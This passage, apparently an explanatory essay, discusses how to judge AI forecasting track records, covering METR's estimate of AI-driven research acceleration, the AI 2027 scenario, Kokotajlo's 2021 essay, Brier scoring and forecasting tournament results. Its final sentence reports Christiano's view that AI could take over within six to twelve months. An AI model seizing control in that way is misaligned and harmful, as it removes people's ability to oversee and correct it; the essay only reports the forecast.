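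By November, reality was ahead of the scenario on a closely related measure. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, its own contribution is between 1.2 and 2.4 times, so the five-month lead is very uncertain.

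### Whether informal predictions make a track record

Most public predictions about AI have no probability attached and no agreed criteria for judging them. In the 2022 LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the user Jotto999 argued that such predictions do not amount to a track record. Jotto999 criticised Yudkowsky, who had mocked Metaculus forecasters for being slow to shorten their AI timelines, and argued that a real record requires forecasts that people register in advance, state clearly, give with probabilities, and make often enough to rule out luck and selective memory.

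The argument against these standards is that they would discard nearly everything people wrote about AI before forecasting sites began covering it. A person who publicly describes a surprising future still takes a risk, and readers can see whether it came true.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* is the best example for that side. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post promoting the later scenario, says that he "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. The essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda it predicted did not appear. The essay still seems to have been unusually good, but without probabilities nobody can calculate how good. If many other well-informed people would have written something similar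 in 2021, its success is weak evidence that Kokotajlo forecasts better than they do. Readers also know of the essay partly because it succeeded.

Grading predictions as true or false afterwards ignores how confident each forecaster was. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public statements about that year. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, which the post rates "mostly false" while noting that AI's abilities are uneven. Another person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and none did. Only the second statement gives a numerical probability, so only it can receive a proper score, in this case a Brier score of 0.36. A table of true-or-false verdicts would mark both statements as wrong, along with a 99% forecast of the same mathematical result.

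Some graders try to avoid being too generous. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of that name, marks claims whose deadlines have not passed as open or pending, and does not count two claims as successes despite favourable headlines. This prevents premature credit, but the total still depends on how the grader divides the essay into claims, since splitting one correct trend into five claims produces five successes.

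Informal predictions are some evidence of insight, especially if they were detailed and unpopular at the time. But they cannot show that a forecaster was more accurate than Metaculus, because that comparison requires probabilities from both, and informal predictions don't include them.

### Whether near-term accuracy carries over to takeoff

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its tournament partly to learn whether people who forecast well over a few years hold distinctive views about the long run. So far, it has found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk, and none was statistically significant.

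Forecasting skill could still be useful for long-run questions despite this result, because luck in the scores hides real relationships. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that reflects skill. If that share were a tenth, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, so the study would usually miss it. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons. On the AI questions alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters, and they had also given much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and four related results are too few to show that more accurate forecasters tend to be more concerned about AI.

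A more basic reason for caution is that people can forecast next year's benchmark scores by extending a trend, whatever they believe about takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* and share its record, but in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. The scenario's record cannot show which of them is right. Its predictions for 2025 concern the years before takeoff, so even a perfect match would have left the speed of takeoff untested.

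A correct near-term prediction should raise trust in a view of takeoff only if the result was more likely on that view than on rival views. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research come closest to meeting this condition, because arguments for fast takeoff rely on that feedback. A doubling of the speed of AI progress, caused mostly by AI, is therefore more relevant than a high score in mathematics. It is also much harder to measure, and even people who accept the measurement disagree about what it implies.

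After METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed it down. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.
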